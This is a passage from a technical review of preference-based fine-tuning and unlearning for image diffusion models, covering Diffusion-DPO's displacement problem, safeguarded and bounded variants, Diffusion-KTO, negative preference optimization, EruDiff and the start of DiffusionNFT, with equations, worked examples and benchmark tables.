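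The side effect outweighs the improvement when $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, which is possible only if $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$. Training tends to make $g_l$ the longer of the two, because raising the dispreferred image's error also tends to lengthen its gradient. A pair can therefore become harmful during training even if it was harmless at the start.

Razin and colleagues derived a score of the same form for language models. They add up the model's internal representations of each response in a pair, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement. Removing those pairs protected the refusal rate better than adding ordinary training on the preferred responses.

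This result raises a concern about the matched pairs that Park and colleagues use for unlearning, which are designed to be as similar as possible. The two images' gradients cancel on the content they share only while they are about equally strong there. If the dispreferred image's gradient grows, training also pushes the model away from the shared content, such as the woman and the forest in their example.

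Different pairs also interfere with one another. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) first trained a language model on a single pair. The preferred response became more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, as intended. When they took a step on a whole dataset of pairs, many preferred responses became less likely, which they attribute partly to similarities in meaning between responses. Pick-a-Pic has about 14 pairs per prompt, so a preferred image of a violinist in one pair may closely resemble a dispreferred one in another. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred responses also lost probability on test data.

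Similarity may not be the only cause. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, which penalises drift from the reference model only on the responses in the dataset. If a response outside the dataset scores at least as well, the best solution to this objective reduces the probability of every response in the dataset, including the preferred ones, to at most $1/e$ (about 37 per cent) of its original value. The proof concerns language models, but its condition would be easy to meet with images, because there are surely better pictures of a violinist than the two in any pair.

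### Errors and scores during training

Fu and colleagues recorded both errors while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic for 2,000 steps of 2,048 pairs each. With Diffusion-DPO, the gap between the errors widened as intended, but both rose relative to the reference model. The preferred error also drifted upward with DMPO. Fu and colleagues describe DSPO as more balanced, because it gives the preferred image more weight as training goes on.

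In a longer run with Diffusion-DPO, PickScore and HPSv2 rose early, then levelled off or fell. The pictures became oversaturated and developed texture artefacts. The loss still improved steadily, so it helps to plot the preferred image's error separately.

*ACPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text. DPO's implicit reward is the scaled log-ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. For preferred answers, this reward rose briefly and then declined. It ended near +2 for preferred answers and −25 for dispreferred ones, so about 25 points of the 27-point gap came from making dispreferred answers less likely. Preferred answers were still more likely than under the reference model, so this was not displacement in the strict sense.

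The error on preferred images can rise as generated pictures get worse without being the cause. Training for too long, for example, could cause both. A better test is to keep that error from rising and see whether the pictures improve.

### A limit on the dispreferred gradient

Diffusion-SDPO, short for safeguarded DPO, does this by multiplying the dispreferred gradient by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The training step becomes $-\eta(g_w - \lambda g_l)$, and the preferred error changes by approximately

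$$-\eta\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \lambda\, g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

The error does not rise as long as the bracket is zero or positive. If $g_w\cdot g_l$ is zero or negative, any weight is safe. If it is positive, rearranging gives

$$\lambda \le \frac{\lVert g_w\rVert^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with $g_w = (1,0)$ and $g_l = (2,1)$. Then $\lVert g_w\rVert^2 = 1$ and $g_w\cdot g_l = 2$, so the limit is 0.5. Fu and colleagues multiply the limit by $1-\mu$, where $\mu$ is a safety margin called the slack. A slack of 0.6 lowers the weight to 0.2. The table gives the first-order changes in units of $\eta$.

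| Weight $\lambda$ | Preferred error | Dispreferred error | Preferred minus dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Diffusion-DPO) | +1 | +3 | −2 |
| 0.5 (the limit) | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 (slack of 0.6) | −0.6 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| 0 (preferred image only) | −1 | −2 | +1 |

At full weight, the step separates the images quickly but makes the preferred one worse. At a weight of 0.2, it improves the preferred image but improves the dispreferred one more, so the gap between them narrows. The slack controls the balance between these two failures, and Fu and colleagues recommend raising it if the preferred image's error drifts upwards and lowering it if the gap stops widening.

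### The output-space shortcut

A real model has billions of weights, and computing both full gradients for every pair is expensive. Fu and colleagues instead compare the gradients with respect to the network's output. For each image, this is the difference between the predicted and the true noise, which training already computes. The weight becomes

$$\lambda_{\text{safe}} = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\lVert o_w\rVert^2}{o_w\cdot o_l}, \qquad o = \epsilon_\theta - \epsilon$$

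The scaling factor stays between 0 and 1, and equals 1 if $o_w\cdot o_l$ is zero or negative. It applies only to the dispreferred gradient and doesn't change the loss value. A training step took 184 seconds with this shortcut, compared with 183 for plain Diffusion-DPO and 314 with the full gradients. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the shortcut reached a PickScore of 21.74, compared with 21.76 for the full calculation.

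But the guarantee does not hold for the shortcut. The true limit equals the output-space ratio times a factor that depends on how the weights affect each prediction, and Fu and colleagues rely on the slack to cover this factor. The shortcut compares outputs position by position, but largely the same weights draw a hand wherever it appears. Two images with errors in different places could therefore still conflict strongly in the weights.

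In their experiment on FLUX.1-dev, an open model with 12 billion parameters, most of the protection came from the slack, a constant that the developers chose by hand. They set it to 0.99, and $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ was typically about 0.1. The ratio before slack must then have been about 10, which the upper limit of 1 would have reduced to full weight. Without the slack, the formula would typically have offered no protection.

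The guarantee has two other gaps. It rests on a first-order approximation, so a large step can still raise the error on the preferred image where the loss curves sharply. It also applies to each pair separately, but every update combines many pairs, so pushing away from one pair's dispreferred image can still raise the error on another pair's preferred image.

### Results with the safeguard

The scores in the table are for HPSv2 prompts, with PickScore and HPSv2 multiplied by 100.

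| Model and measure | Before fine-tuning | Preferred only | Diffusion-DPO | With SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, PickScore | 20.88 | 21.68 | 21.31 | 21.74 |
| SD 1.5, HPSv2 | 26.97 | 28.38 | 27.43 | 28.27 |
| SD 1.5, ImageReward | −0.047 | 0.662 | 0.171 | 0.621 |
| SDXL, PickScore | 22.90 | 22.28 | 22.88 | 23.08 |
| SDXL, HPSv2 | 29.00 | 28.83 | 29.27 | 29.38 |
| SDXL, ImageReward | 0.905 | 0.853 | 1.016 | 1.033 |

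The safeguard doubled Diffusion-DPO's PickScore gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On SDXL the improvement was smaller, and the aesthetic score fell slightly on all three sets of test prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguard helped DMPO about as much as it helped Diffusion-DPO, but it made little difference to DSPO, whose PickScore rose only from 21.68 to 21.72. DSPO has no separate term that pushes the model away from the dispreferred image, so this result fits the explanation that the push causes the harm.

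Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images, scored 29.86 on HPSv2 before fine-tuning. Diffusion-DPO raised this only to 29.97, while the safeguarded version raised it to 30.82 and also improved the editing scores.

The largest difference was on FLUX.1-dev. Diffusion-DPO lowered its PickScore from 22.52 to 19.98 and its score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt describes, from 0.66 to 0.23. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 prevented the collapse but left the model almost unchanged. With the safeguard and the original learning rate, PickScore rose to 23.14 and GenEval to 0.71. Fu and colleagues do not compare a learning rate between those two, so plain Diffusion-DPO might also have worked with careful tuning.

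These results support the view that a rising preferred error damages image quality, though the scores all come from automatic measures. In the training curves with the safeguard, the preferred error fell early and stayed low, but the dispreferred error also fell, meaning the model got better at denoising the rejected images even as its own pictures improved. That may be acceptable for a developer who wants better images of violinists, but it would be a poor sign for one who wants the model to stop producing nudity.

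### Bounding the dispreferred term

Bounded DPO changes the loss itself. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that the DPO loss for a language model can approach its minimum simply because the dispreferred response's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the preferred one. The logarithm of that probability falls without limit, so it can come to dominate the loss. Their remedy replaces the model's probability for the dispreferred response with a mixture:

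$$p_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\, p_\theta + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the trained model's share of the mixture, so $p_{\text{mix}}$ can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{ref}}$. At $\lambda = 0.9$, that floor is a tenth of the reference probability, and the log-ratio for the dispreferred response can't go below $\log 0.1 = -2.30$. Cutting the dispreferred response's probability to 1 per cent of the original gives a log-ratio of −4.61 in ordinary DPO but only −2.22 in the bounded version. Cutting it to zero would lower the bounded log-ratio by less than another 0.09, so any large further reduction in the loss has to come from the preferred response.

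The mixture also limits how far the preferred response's probability can fall. If training starts at the reference model and the loss on a single pair falls at every step, the preferred log-ratio can't drop below the mixture's log-ratio, which is at least $\log(1-\lambda)$. This guarantee is weak at $\lambda = 0.9$, where the preferred response can still lose up to 90 per cent of its original probability.

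Tee and colleagues adapted the method to diffusion models by replacing the probabilities with exponentials of scaled denoising errors. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 they used $\beta = 2000$, which multiplies the bounded term in their formula. The dispreferred image could then contribute up to about 4,605 to the sigmoid's input. But a pair loses nearly all its influence once that input reaches 4, so the loss as written would almost never reach the bound.

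The mixture's derivative still gives the dispreferred gradient a weight of 0.9 instead of 1 from the first step. In practice, this makes the diffusion version resemble SDPO with a mild, nearly fixed weight, which could explain its modest results. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reached a PickScore of 21.15, compared with 21.01 for Diffusion-DPO, and their uncertainty intervals just touch. On SDXL, it scored lower than Diffusion-DPO, at 22.36 compared with 22.59. The bound appears to have helped more in Diff-SNPO, which trains one network on both normal and reversed preferences. Without the bound, the preferred images' estimated likelihood fell and the pictures became blurry.

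### Penalties and caps

DPO-Positive (DPOP), also developed for language models, leaves the dispreferred term unchanged and subtracts a penalty from the sigmoid's input whenever the preferred response is less likely under the trained model than under the reference model. In terms of denoising errors, the penalty is $\lambda B\max(0,\Delta_w)$, where $\lambda$ now sets its strength.

In the opening example, a penalty strength of 2 reduces the sigmoid's input from 4 to 2 and raises the loss from 0.018 to 0.127. The penalty also triples the weight on the preferred image's error while that error is above the reference level. But if the dispreferred image's error rises by another 0.002, the input returns to 4 with no improvement in the preferred image. Cho and colleagues similarly criticize DPOP in language models because its loss can still reach its minimum just by making the dispreferred response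 less likely.

They also examine a loss that adds ordinary training on the preferred response with a constant weight, much as MaPO does for images. This raises the probability of the preferred response, but the right weight is hard to choose. In their example, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 did not fix DPO's problem, a weight of 1 worked well, and a weight of 10 moved the model far from the reference. The balance between the two terms also shifts during training, because the pairwise term fades as the model separates the two responses and the added term does not.

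*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method, a cap, in applying Diffusion-DPO to diffusion models that control robot arms. It replaces the dispreferred change $\Delta_l$ with $\min(\Delta_l, 0.02)$ and adds a penalty that pulls the error back down if $\Delta_l$ exceeds the cap. The loss's scale is set to 1, so a gap of 0.02 hardly reduces the pair's weight, and without the cap the loss would keep pushing the error up almost as strongly.

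In the opening example, a cap of 0.002 would lower the sigmoid's input from 4 to 1. This would raise the pair's weight from 0.018 to 0.269, leaving much more pull on the preferred image. Rho and colleagues found that their changes made training substantially more stable, but they also clipped gradients and averaged weights, so it is unclear how much the cap contributed.

Fu and colleagues compared several of these approaches on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their own implementation of DPOP reached a PickScore of 21.44, compared with 21.31 for Diffusion-DPO and 21.24 for MaPO. SDPO reached 21.58 with a fixed weight and 21.74 with the adaptive weight. More than half of SDPO's gain over Diffusion-DPO therefore came from simply turning down the dispreferred gradient.

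### Do the dispreferred images add anything?

Fine-tuning on preferred images alone, which removes the dispreferred gradient instead of just reducing it, works well on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but not on SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it beat Diffusion-DPO in 14 of 15 comparisons across five measures and three sets of prompts, and the other was a near tie. It also beat safeguarded Diffusion-DPO in six of the 15, including ImageReward on all three prompt sets. On SDXL, it scored below the model without fine-tuning in all 15 comparisons.

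Tee and colleagues suggest that the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic, though better than the images they were paired with, are less attractive than what SDXL already produces, so copying them makes SDXL worse. This would explain why the safeguard and Bounded DPO, which both put relatively more weight on copying those images, lowered Diffusion-DPO's aesthetic score on SDXL. If this explanation is right, preferred-only training does poorly on SDXL because of these particular images, and using better ones would fix the problem.

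Another possibility is that supervised fine-tuning lets the model drift too far. Supervised fine-tuning has no reference model and no weight that shrinks once a pair is well separated, so it keeps training on every preferred image at full weight. The learning rate and the length of training would then matter a great deal, which could explain why teams disagree about whether such training helps or harms SDXL. Stopping earlier or penalizing drift might solve the problem without dispreferred images.

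The dispreferred images may also carry information that the preferred ones lack. Training a model only to imitate good examples does not directly push it beyond them, whereas the difference between a good and a bad example also gives it a direction to move in. Rho and colleagues' robot experiments offer some support for this. When the desired behaviour was already common, repeatedly training on preferred examples worked about as well as their own method, which uses classifier-free guidance. Imitation had little effect when the behaviour was rare or absent, while capped Diffusion-DPO produced a measurable shift. SDXL is in a similar position if its own images are already better than the preferred ones, because it can then improve only by going beyond them.

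On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best evidence that dispreferred images help comes from DMPO with the safeguard, which beat preferred-only training on all five measures for both HPSv2 and Pick-a-Pic prompts. The margin was small, with a PickScore of 21.82 against 21.68 on HPSv2 prompts, and Fu and colleagues had tested different slack values on those same prompts. For a weak model with good preferred images, adding dispreferred ones seems to help a little if the loss limits their influence, and to do harm if it does not.

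Dispreferred images seem to contribute more on SDXL, but the comparison with preferred-only training doesn't separate the effect of image quality from the effect of drift. To tell them apart, a developer could fine-tune SDXL on preferred images that are clearly better than its own output, while limiting drift, and then add the dispreferred images without changing anything else.

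## Learning from thumbs-down labels and from failures alone

A developer may have a folder of six-fingered violinists and no better version of any of them. Pairwise losses can't use such a folder, because they need a preferred image for every dispreferred one. The simplest alternative is to run ordinary training in reverse, so that each step raises the denoising error on the bad images instead of lowering it:

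$$L_{\text{ascent}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

Papers call this gradient ascent or, as in *BEND* (2026), NegGrad. It is still a common baseline. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026), for example, applies it to one-step image models by flipping the sign of their training loss. The method takes little compute, but it has no stopping point and does not identify what is wrong with a bad image.

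### An objective with no floor

Because denoising error has no upper limit, the reversed loss has no lowest value. The gradient also grows with the error, as in Diffusion-DPO, but gradient ascent has no shrinking weight to slow it. If training could move the prediction directly with a step size of 0.05, each step would multiply its distance from the target by 1.1 and the squared error by 1.21, so the squared error would more than double every four steps. Real training changes shared model weights, and common optimisers rescale the steps, so the growth would not follow this pattern exactly.

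Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied the same problem in language models. They used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors and then tried to make it forget some of them. When they used gradient ascent to remove 1 per cent of the authors, forgetting was best at the sixth training step and then got sharply worse. The model's other abilities also collapsed, and its answers turned into gibberish. Stopping early would help, but they found no pattern in the best time to stop.

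One remedy is to give the bad images a fixed target. *Unleashing Uncertainty* (2025) trains an image diffusion model to produce pure noise instead of a forbidden class, so the training has a definite end. ReTrack, a method for removing memorised pictures, steers the model towards similar images it should keep. However, *BEND* found that on Stable Diffusion this redirection collapsed onto a single image.

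Training a model to give a fixed response to bad examples can also change its response to other inputs. In the TOFU tests, models trained to answer "I don't know" about authors they were meant to forget gave similar answers to commonsense questions. An image model trained to produce static instead of six-fingered violinists might also produce static instead of other violinists.

Another remedy is to limit the size of the gradient. *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (2025) compared squared error with a loss that has bounded gradients. In one example, the two losses gave comparable images after 500 steps, but the model trained with squared error suddenly produced degenerate images before that. The bounded loss also preserved more of the model's other abilities.

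### Which part of the image is bad?

The denoising error adds up differences over the whole picture. If the violinist's hand covers 2 per cent of the picture and the errors are spread evenly, 98 per cent of the push acts on the rest. Limiting the size of the push does not change this distribution.

A larger folder of failures helps only partly. Across a hundred pictures, the curtains and faces vary, so training doesn't push the model far from any particular curtain or face. But every picture contains a violin, a bow and a hand as well as the sixth finger, and the images alone don't identify which of these is the problem.

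Good images can also become harder to denoise, as with Diffusion-DPO, and gradient ascent has no term meant to prevent this. Park and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with matched pairs, but it is easier to add good images that aren't matched to the bad ones. If those images include violinists with five fingers on each hand, they give the model some evidence that violins and hands are acceptable.

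### Diffusion-KTO: one label per image

Diffusion-KTO, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a good or bad label for each image. It adapts Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a method for language models named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory. The theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, such as their current wealth, rather than by its absolute value.

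Diffusion-KTO uses the same implicit reward as Diffusion-DPO, $q = -B\Delta$, which is positive if the model has improved on the image. The objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U\big(w\,(q - q_{\text{ref}})\big)\big]$$

The label $w$ is $+1$ for a good image and $-1$ for a bad one. Because the utility function $U$ always increases with its input, training raises $q$ for good images, which lowers their denoising error. It lowers $q$ for bad images, which raises their error.

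The reference point $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the average log-ratio over unrelated examples in the batch, or zero if that average is negative. It estimates how far the model has moved from the reference model overall. Suppose $q_{\text{ref}} = 1$. A good image with $q = 1$ has improved only as much as the average, so the input to $U$ is zero. A bad image with $q = 0$ is below the average, so its input is $+1$, even though the model's error on that image has not changed.

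With only one image, the prompt-dependent term $\beta\log Z(c)$ no longer cancels, and Diffusion-KTO uses the same reference point for every prompt in the batch. An image for a difficult prompt therefore has to meet the same standard as one for an easy prompt.

Li and colleagues tried three utility functions. The sigmoid, $\sigma(z)$, follows prospect theory. The loss-averse function, $\log\sigma(z)$, has the same shape as in Diffusion-DPO. The risk-seeking function is $-\log\sigma(-z)$. The table shows the weight each function puts on a bad image's gradient when $B = 1000$ and $q_{\text{ref}} = 0$.

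| Change in the bad image's error | Sigmoid | Loss-averse | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.004 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| −0.002 | 0.105 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| +0.002 | 0.105 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| +0.004 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

The risk-seeking function pushes hardest on images that training has already suppressed and hardly at all on those that the model has moved towards. The loss-averse function does the reverse. The sigmoid gives less weight to an image the further the model has moved towards or away from it, which Li and colleagues say makes it more robust to noisy and contradictory labels. However, it also does little to correct the model once it has moved strongly towards an image correctly labelled as bad.

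They compared the functions on points in a plane, with a desirable cluster next to an undesirable one. The model trained with the loss-averse function avoided the undesirable cluster so strongly that its samples also missed the desirable one. Training with the risk-seeking function had much the same effect as training on desirable points alone, and the model still produced some undesirable ones. The sigmoid gave the best balance and also the highest PickScore on real images.

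### What Diffusion-KTO achieved

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on their labels from Pick-a-Pic. They drew 80 per cent of the training examples from the quarter of the images labelled good because this gave the best PickScore. Each good image was therefore about 12 times as likely to be drawn as each bad one.

Diffusion-KTO reports 10,000 training steps on four processors, with two images per processor at each step. Unless each step combined several batches, the model saw 80,000 images, of which about 16,000 were bad examples, or roughly 2 per cent of the bad examples available. The results are therefore mostly evidence about learning from good images with some bad ones mixed in.

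The table shows how often each measure favoured Diffusion-KTO on Pick-a-Pic prompts. The paper also reports ImageReward and HPSv2, but it appears to have swapped their column headings.

| Compared with | PickScore | Aesthetic score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 85.2% | 86.0% | 62.0% |
| Training on good images only | 72.8% | 56.4% | 64.8% |
| Training with "good image" and "bad image" in the prompts | 73.6% | 50.6% | 62.8% |
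| Diffusion-DPO | 61.8% | 74.2% | 53.2% |

The method in the third row is a useful comparison because it uses bad images without pushing the model away from them. The developer adds "good image" or "bad image" to the start of each prompt and trains normally on both kinds. This method matched Diffusion-KTO on visual appeal but did clearly worse on PickScore.

Diffusion-KTO's lead over Diffusion-DPO depends on the prompts. On PartiPrompts, another standard set, Diffusion-KTO won 52.7 per cent of PickScore comparisons, which is little better than chance given the margin of error. Human judges preferred it to Diffusion-DPO 69 per cent of the time and to a model trained on good images alone 72 per cent. The human study collected 300 responses across three comparisons. If each comparison had 100, these percentages are uncertain by about nine points.

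Training with Diffusion-KTO or Diffusion-DPO did not reduce nudity. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, a safety checker flagged 4.4 per cent of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 5.4 per cent from Diffusion-KTO and 5.8 per cent from Diffusion-DPO. People had labelled the training images by preference, and some of the ones they preferred were probably explicit. General thumbs-down data is therefore a poor substitute for a dataset that labels the forbidden content.

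Later work has used Diffusion-KTO as a component and as a baseline. *CompAlign* (2025) applies the Diffusion-KTO objective to complex prompts and uses an automatic evaluator to label images good or bad. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) replaces the losing image with a losing prompt. Its KTO version scored below the original Diffusion-KTO on ImageReward and HPS, so Diffusion-KTO was still competitive on Stable Diffusion 1.5 a year later. Li and colleagues also tested Diffusion-KTO on Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not on SDXL, where other preference methods rank differently.

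### The forget-only loss

Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep gradient ascent's independence from good examples without its collapse. They started from the DPO loss and deleted the preferred response:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{ref}}}\Big)$$

They called the method negative preference optimization, or NPO. Its gradient is the ascent gradient times a weight that depends on $r = p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$, the bad response's current probability as a fraction of its original one:

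$$W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

At the start of training, $r = 1$ and $W = 1$, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, the weight falls to 0.18 when the response's probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. A response that training has already suppressed therefore has little further effect. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight at a hundredth is still 0.77, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, the method becomes gradient ascent.

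The loss approaches its minimum of zero only as the probability of the bad response approaches zero, so training can keep changing the model, but more and more slowly. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under the forget-only loss. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies the distance by about 100 under ascent and by about 2 under the forget-only loss. The proof assumes that the examples to forget are nearly unrelated to one another, and a folder of violinist pictures would not meet that assumption.

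On TOFU, the forget-only loss was much more stable than ascent, but it worked best when combined with ordinary training on the data the model should keep. When the model had to forget 10 per cent of the authors, this combination was the only method that forgot them to a meaningful degree and kept most of the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues were surprised that the added training also improved forgetting, up to a point. They suggest that it preserves the general form of an answer while the forget-only loss removes particular facts.

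The method is still a standard baseline for language models, as in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026). Its initials, NPO, cause confusion in work on images because Diffusion-NPO and "Diff.-NPO" are not image versions of the forget-only loss. Diffusion-NPO supplies a negative branch for guidance, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses "Diff.-NPO" for a method based on Nash equilibrium, a concept from game theory.

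### A version for images

Replacing the log-ratio with the change in denoising error gives such a version, up to a constant factor:

$$L_{\text{forget}} \propto -\log\sigma(B\,\Delta_l)$$

This is the Diffusion-DPO loss with the preferred image's change held at zero. The loss-averse column in the table of utility functions gives its weight on the bad image's gradient. This weight shrinks fast enough to outweigh the gradient's growth. The only way to reduce this loss is to make the bad image harder to denoise, whereas Diffusion-DPO can also reduce its loss by making the preferred image easier to denoise.

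Image researchers seem to have used closely related losses more than this loss itself, so its behaviour on images is mostly inferred. It would probably work poorly on models distilled to generate an image in two to eight steps. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that preference losses based on noise-prediction error cause much less forgetting in such models.

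In an ordinary diffusion model, the error in the predicted noise at any given step is proportional to the error in the clean image that the prediction implies. Some distilled models break this relation by mixing part of the noisy input directly into their output. Instead of the noise error, Patel and colleagues measure how much the predicted clean image differs between two neighbouring steps. They tested this on pairs of images, not on failures alone, but the forget-only loss depends on the same noise-prediction error.

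### EruDiff: training on failed generations

*ERUDIFF* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies a loss closely related to the forget-only loss to large image models, to help them handle prompts that require factual knowledge. For example, a prompt might ask for Albert Einstein's favourite musical instrument. A model may not connect this phrase with a violin, even though it can draw a violin when the prompt names one. Guo and colleagues call the first kind of prompt implicit and the second explicit.

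Every training iteration begins with a matching step, which supplies the positive signal. The model generates an image from the implicit prompt, and training moves the result towards what the frozen original model would produce from the explicit prompt. No person has to choose good images, but the trained model also learns any errors the frozen model makes when drawing explicit prompts.

The second step tries to correct these errors using failures only. It uses the Diffusion-KTO objective with a sigmoid utility and labels every image as bad:

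$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\sigma\big(-(q - q_{\text{ref}})\big)\big]$$

To collect the failures, Guo and colleagues generated 1,000 images with the original model and scored them with SciScore, a reward model for scientific accuracy. They counted any image that scored below the average as a failure. This rule would normally select about half the images, however good the model was. According to the main text, the failures came from explicit prompts, but the appendix gives implicit ones, which makes it harder to tell which errors this step corrects.

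The table shows SciScore for FLUX.1-dev on two test sets. The first has the same style as the training prompts, and the second has more varied scenes.

| Training | Familiar style | Varied scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.31 | 27.54 |
| Matching step only | 31.99 | 32.82 |
| Matching, with failures chosen by CLIP score | 32.93 | 33.44 |
| Matching, with failures chosen by SciScore | 33.70 | 34.54 |
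| Matching, with failures and successes | 33.83 | 34.19 |

Training on failures added about 1.7 points on both test sets, compared with 8.7 and 5.3 points for the matching step. Part of the 1.7 may reflect quirks of SciScore, which both selected the failures and graded the results. Choosing the failures by CLIP score avoids this problem, so the resulting gains of 0.9 and 0.6 points are better evidence that training on failures helps.

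Adding successful images raised one score slightly and lowered the other. This fits Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the matching step had already provided the positive information. They did not report training on failures without the matching step, so the experiment shows that failures can refine a model that has another source of positive guidance, but not that they can replace that source. The matching step also works without training on failures, raising FLUX.1-dev's score on WISE, a test of general knowledge, from 0.50 to 0.64.

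### When failures can be enough

The evidence favours training on failures alone only when the target is narrow. On TOFU, several methods could forget 1 per cent of the fictitious authors this way, but forgetting larger shares increasingly required training on the data to be kept as well. When Zhang and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the authors, they gave the loss on the kept data 12 times the weight of the forget-only loss. For an image model, "six fingers on a bow hand" is a narrow target, but "images people dislike" is far too broad, because the rejected images have so much in common with the good ones.

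Updates also need to stay small. EruDiff trains a rank-16 LoRA on the attention layers, which limits how much of the model can change, and its sigmoid weight on each failure shrinks as that failure becomes less likely. In the TOFU tests, the models that moved furthest from their original predictions on the forgotten material produced gibberish. A moderate change that levelled off gave better results, so a steadily rising error on the bad images doesn't mean that training is working.

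Both the forget-only loss and Diffusion-KTO compare the model with a frozen reference model. If every training image is bad, this comparison limits how far the model moves on those images but does not directly limit changes elsewhere. Park and colleagues found that even the built-in penalty of a pairwise loss did not preserve enough of the model's abilities, so they added a separate term that keeps its predictions on pure noise close to the original model's. Patel and colleagues also added a term to preserve other content.

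EruDiff protects related content more directly. Teaching the model about Einstein's favourite instrument at first damaged its ability to draw Einstein. Guo and colleagues therefore devoted a fifth of the matching steps to explicit prompts and single phrases such as "Albert Einstein", with the original model's output as the target.

A developer who has only the images of six-fingered violinists could do something similar without collecting any preferred images. While training with a forget-only loss, the developer could keep the model's predictions close to the reference model's on prompts for pianists, handshakes and empty concert halls. Prompts for violinists are harder to protect, because the reference model's output for them includes the six-fingered hands. The developer would need at least some pictures of five-fingered hands for those prompts.

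## Negative samples in online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the model generates a group of images for each prompt, a reward model or a fixed rule scores them, and training moves the model towards the high-scoring images and away from the low-scoring ones. The updated model then generates new images, and the cycle repeats. A developer who has no pictures of violinists with five fingers on each hand can often get some from the model itself, because even a model that usually draws hands badly may get a few right in 24 attempts.

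The low-scoring images are negative examples of the model's current faults, unlike the dispreferred images in Pick-a-Pic, which came from other models. These failures also change as the model is trained. If the model stops adding fingers but starts bending the bow, bent bows appear among the next failures. However, the developer has to generate and score images throughout training, and the quality of each update is limited by the quality of the scores.

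### Turning scores into successes and failures

The simplest way to use a group of scored images is rejection fine-tuning: keep the high scorers, discard the rest and train on what remains in the ordinary way. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, argue that this wastes the failures. Their method, whose name stands for diffusion negative-aware fine-tuning, first converts each raw score $R$ into a number between 0 and 1:

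$$r = \frac12 + \frac12\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{R-\bar R}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average score for the prompt, $Z$ is a scale such as the standard deviation of all scores, and "clip" limits values to the range from −1 to 1. The method treats $r$ as the probability that the image is a success.

Suppose four images of violinists score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, and $Z$ is 0.2. Their values of $r$ are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Rejection fine-tuning would keep each image with probability $r$, which raises the average $r$ from 0.5 across the group to 0.75 among the kept images. In theory, training on those images should improve the model.

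The standard rises as the model improves. Once the group averages 0.8, a picture of a violinist that scores 0.7 has an $r$ of only 0.25. But even when every picture in a group is excellent, the worst one still counts as a failure, as the loser of a comparison does in Diffusion-DPO.

### The loss

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and many other recent models predict a velocity instead of the noise. They mix image and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The velocity, $v = \epsilon - x_0$, points from the image to the noise, and the sampler follows the predicted velocity backwards to generate an image. For a given noisy image, the error in the noise implied by the predicted velocity is $1-t$ times the error in the velocity. The squared velocity error is therefore the denoising error with a different weight at each step.

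DiffusionNFT keeps the model that generated the images, with velocity $v_{\text{old}}$, and trains a copy with velocity $v_\theta$. It combines the two predictions in two ways:

$$v^+ = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta\,v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta\,v_\theta$$

At $\beta = 1$, $v^+$ is simply the new prediction, and $v^-$ is its mirror image on the other side of the old one. Training adds fresh noise to each generated picture, computes the true velocity $v$ and minimises

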